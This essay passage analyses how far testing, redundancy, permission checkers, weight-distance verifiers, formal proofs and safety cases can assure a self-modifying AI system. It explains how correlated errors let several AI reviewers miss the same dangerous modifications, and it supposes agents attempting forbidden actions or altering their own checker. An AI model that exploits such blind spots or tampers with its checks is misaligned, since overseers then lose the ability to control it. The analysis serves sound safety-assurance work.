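Testing can't settle which of these is right. To confirm that two versions almost never fail together, a tester has to bound their rate of joint failure, which takes about as long as testing the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If the actual rate were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

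Experiments with less reliable programs have produced evidence against independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, all written from one specification, on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli add that such experiments can cast doubt on independence in very reliable software but can't establish it, because the versions tested have to fail fairly often to produce any data.

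Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee gave a simple explanation in 1985, which is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random 10% of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. They actually do so on

1% × 10% × 10%,

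or one in 10,000, even though the teams never spoke to each other.

AI models have more in common than programming teams do, since developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that picked at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models get more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

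Shared blind spots weaken a gate that relies on several AI reviewers. If each of three reviewers misses 10% of dangerous modifications and their errors are independent, all three will miss only one in 1,000. But if they share a blind spot that covers 5% of dangerous modifications, all three will miss at least one in 20. The worst arrangement is probably to have a candidate reviewed by copies of the model that wrote it.

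Redundancy can still be valuable. According to Bishop, studies of separately written versions suggest that it can reduce failures by up to about a hundredfold, though this is far less than the theoretical gain.

There is also a way around the independence problem when one of the components is simple enough to be flawless. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 that if a complex system fails on a share p of demands, and a simple backup has a probability d of containing any defect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most

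p × d.

In the worst case, a defective backup fails every time the main system does. But whether the backup is defective doesn't change from one demand to the next, so developers can multiply the main system's failure rate by the probability that the backup is defective. For example, if an agent attempts a forbidden action once in 10,000 tasks, and its developers are 99% sure that the program checking its permissions is flawless, the chance that a forbidden action gets through is at most one in a million per task. The developers then have to justify the 99% and keep the agent from modifying the checker.

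### Limiting what a modification can change

For some small modifications, a developer can work out in advance how much the system's behaviour could change. Scrivens proposes a verifier that accepts a change only if the new weights are within a distance m/L of a safe version, where m is the safety margin and L is an upper limit on how fast behaviour can change as the weights change.

Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, changing only a small add-on with 147,456 adjustable parameters. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the permitted region were safe, as were 92 of the 100 outside it. The verifier therefore accepted 50 of the 142 safe changes, or 35%, and none of the eight unsafe ones.

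The 35% figure depends on how many changes Scrivens drew from inside and outside the region. With 500 from inside and 100 from outside, it would have been about 84%. The guarantee is also conditional, because Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five for safety. For networks of this type, Scrivens has an unconditional bound only up to 17,408 adjustable numbers.

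Scrivens set the permitted region by capping the distance at 2.53. The formula m/L would have allowed a distance of about 97, given a margin of 16.3 and an L of 0.168. The unsafe changes all lay more than 1.5 times as far out as the cap, and the formula alone would have accepted any that lay within 97. The cap may therefore have contributed more to safety than the estimated constant L.

Perplexity is also a weak definition of safety. It is an average over ordinary text, so a model with a backdoor or a one-in-a-million failure could easily count as safe. A bound on how much a modification changes some measure supports a safety claim only to the extent that the measure reflects safety.

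Another restriction is to let the system choose only from a fixed list of versions. Scrivens acknowledges that the earlier impossibility result for gates may not apply when the possible modifications form a discrete set. Suppose an agent can change only ten on/off settings, which gives 1,024 possible versions. To be 95% confident that every version fails less than once in a million demands, a tester needs about 10 million failure-free tests of each, or 10 billion in all. The tester has to do this only once. The agent can then switch among these versions any number of times, as long as its use stays the same and it can't add an eleventh setting. The drawback is that the agent can never make an improvement that its developers didn't put on the list.

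### Proving particular properties

A formal proof covers every input, including those no tester would think of, and AI has made such proofs much easier to write. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. One result is that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash because of a memory error, for any input up to a set size, as long as the program runs as a single thread. A proof may also rest on a mistaken specification or a faulty proof tool, as Bishop notes, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. In a self-modifying system, proofs are most useful for the ordinary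 code that confines the model, such as the gate and the permission checker, and software can recheck them after every change. They are much less useful for the model itself, because nobody has defined sabotage or bad advice formally enough for a proof to rule them out.

### Putting the evidence together

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A simple safety case for the agent with the permission checker might claim at most one failure in a million tasks, because tests show that the agent attempts a forbidden action less than once in 10,000 tasks, and reviews and proofs support 99% confidence in the checker. Using both kinds of evidence makes the claim less dependent on either one. If the tests were unrepresentative and the agent actually attempts a forbidden action once in 100 tasks, the checker still brings the failure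 rate down to one in 10,000.

But the developers may have forgotten to forbid some dangerous action. The tests then wouldn't count it as a failure, and even a flawless checker would allow it. If there is a 1% chance of such an omission, and the agent would take the action once in 100 tasks, this adds a risk of one in 10,000 per task, 100 times the risk originally claimed. Bishop warns that a mistaken specification can defeat all the usual strategies for making software safe. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining different kinds of evidence allows stronger claims, but that these often still fall several orders of magnitude short of the requirement.

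An assessor can include the possibility that the whole argument is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) does this for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. If A means that the safety argument is sound and X is the disaster, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Experts had overlooked a significant flaw in the safety argument for an earlier collider. *Probing the Improbable* therefore calls it generous to assume that only one such argument in 10,000 has a serious error. If the chance of disaster given an error were 0.15%, the total risk would be at least one in 7 million, or about 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people. The safety report couldn't justify a lower figure without a further argument about what happens if the report is wrong, though this doesn't show that the collider was dangerous.

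Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply the same formula to engineering. Suppose regulators are 99% confident that a system fails less than once in a billion demands, and certain that it fails no more than once in 1,000. The worst-case estimate for the next demand is

0.99 × 10^−9 + 0.01 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−5.

This is 10,000 times the approved claim, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Strengthening the claim to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

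Failure-free use reduces the doubt, but slowly. If the assessor is 80% confident in a failure rate of one in 100,000, it takes 1,000 demands without an accident to bring the worst-case estimate down to one in 10,000.

A fall-back claim works sooner. Suppose the regulators in the earlier example can also argue, on separate grounds, that even if the main claim is wrong, there is a 90% chance that the failure rate is no more than one in 100,000. The estimate then falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 900,000. This is a good reason to keep evidence for modest claims in a safety case even when the main claim would make it redundant. *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2025) finds that such arguments help most during early operation, when there is little experience.

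How much doubt is reasonable depends on how often strong claims have turned out to be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, writes that they are "so often wrong" but doesn't give a measured frequency. In a hypothetical example, Strigini supposes that 90% of new airliner models have at most a one-in-10-million chance of an accident per flight, and that the other 10% have a one-in-100 chance. A passenger on a newly certified model would then face a risk of about one in 1,000. Strigini also gives real examples of failed claims, including the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice within two years of entering service and killed 346 people. Strigini, Bishop and Povyakalo plan to analyse airworthiness directives, the orders that regulators issue when they find an unsafe condition in aircraft already in use.

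A developer who modified an AI system 50 times a year and made a safety claim each time would need six years to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of those claims are wrong. By the 3/p rule, that takes 300 correct claims in a row. Even then, the record would not include errors too small for anyone to notice.
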